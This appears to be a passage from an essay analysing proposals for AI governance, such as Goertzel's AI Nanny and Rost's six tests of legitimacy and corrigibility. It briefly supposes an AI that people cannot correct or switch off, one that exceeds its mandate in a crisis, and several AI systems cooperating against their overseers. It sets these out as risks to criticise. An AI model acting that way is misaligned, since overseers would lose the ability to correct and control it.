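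Goertzel's later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would prevent vastly superhuman AI forever. *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes using a human upload, a software copy of a person's mind, arguing that it would differ less from people and so be less risky. But people have abused power throughout history, and the upload could run on every computer in the world.

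In case 1, when testers find a dangerous ability just before release, a guardian could stop the model within seconds, and no rival could gain by ignoring the guardian. It would also have no family to enrich or election to win. Goertzel argues that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a system designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to become greedy.

The objections are serious:

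- **Error.** Nobody knows how to specify such goals precisely. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* cites an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe Nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel replies that the Nanny avoids the hardest one, keeping goals stable through radical self-improvement. That is a fair answer about self-improvement, but the Nanny would still need the right goals at the start. He also concedes that the task is harder if designers have little understanding of how the system works inside, which is true of today's leading models.
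- **Irreversibility.** The inhibition that stops the Nanny from becoming a tyrant would also stop people from correcting it. Goertzel would have it keep an open mind when thoughtful people say it has misread its goals, but he admits that it could misread that instruction too. He accepts the risk because he considers the alternatives worse, and recommends getting to know such a system before giving it much power.
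- **Domination.** The Nanny would be inhibited from doing what a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and it would judge that itself. If a strong majority means two thirds, it could do things that 60% of humanity opposed. Goertzel calls its intelligence only mildly superhuman, yet puts it as far above ours as ours is above that of apes. Nobody asks apes to review a decision.

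Installing the Nanny would also require the most powerful governments to cooperate closely, or one party to act without everyone else's permission. Goertzel thinks leaders will cooperate once they see the dangers. If they did, they could also agree on inspections and limits on training, which they could later repeal.

A more modest version would have AI systems draft, interpret and enforce ordinary law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says this might make law more consistent. But people might not understand the systems' reasoning, and perfect enforcement would end civil disobedience, which people have often used to change unjust laws. Using AI this way could also give unprecedented power to the humans who control the systems, which would recreate the danger of a coup.

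### Can theories of government cope with superintelligence?

In April 2026 Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examined the idea in its most careful form. His hypothetical system has a narrow constitutional task, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. He also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. He then applies six tests, having first tried each on an existing institution:

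| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and assess the reasons for decisions? | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can a body question, judge and punish the system? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or switch it off? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails; needs new theory |
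| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if the system fails? | Fails; better design might help |

Subsidiarity fails because the system's task would keep growing as it succeeded. Legislators would give it more work, it would exceed its mandate in a crisis and get approval afterwards, and the boundaries between problems would be unclear. An independent body could enforce written limits. Resilience fails because everyone would depend on one system. Several systems that check each other could reduce that dependence.

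The other two failures come from the gap in ability itself. Theories of legitimate government assume that citizens can understand the reasons their rulers give. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. By this standard, people would be unfree even under a perfectly kind superintelligence.

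Rost finds that the safeguards would fail together. Suppose legislators, courts and voters each miss an abuse 20% of the time. All three would miss it 0.8% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but they could all miss it 20% of the time if each depended on understanding the same incomprehensible system. Adding overseers helps little unless at least one can judge the system in a different way.

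Rost considers the objection that tests taken from democratic theory are bound to reject a ruler that no human can understand. He answers that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely pass the test of accountability. This shows that the tests aren't biased in general, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because none of those institutions has abilities far beyond human ones. In his second and better reply, he accepts that the tests carry democratic commitments, and treats each failure as a reason to ask whether the theory or the proposal should change.

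He is too quick to suggest that a superintelligence would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people can follow. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A mathematician may need ten years to discover a proof that colleagues can check in a month. Similarly, a system could search millions of possible treaties and present one with reasons that diplomats can assess. This works less well when the reasons depend on predictions that nobody can check in time.

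Rost also calls a proposal inadequate if it fails a single test, although he grants that existing institutions don't pass all six perfectly. His result therefore doesn't show whether rule by such a system would be worse than rival governments controlling it. He leaves out designs with multiple systems, which might do better on domination as well as resilience, but separate systems could share the same faults or cooperate against their overseers. Rost runs an organisation that studies the governance of such systems, so he has an interest in people taking the problem seriously.

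His argument about domination may apply more widely than he intends. If the danger comes from the system's abilities, denying it an official role doesn't remove the danger, because an adviser with the same abilities could interfere just as freely. The remedy would then be to limit the abilities themselves, as OpenAI's proposed cap on superintelligence would.

Systems below such a cap could still do useful work in government where people can check the results. For example, a system might use a data centre's electricity consumption to estimate whether its owner is breaking a limit on training, and flag suspect sites for human inspectors. The inspectors would decide what to do, and the system would be unable to cut off the power itself.
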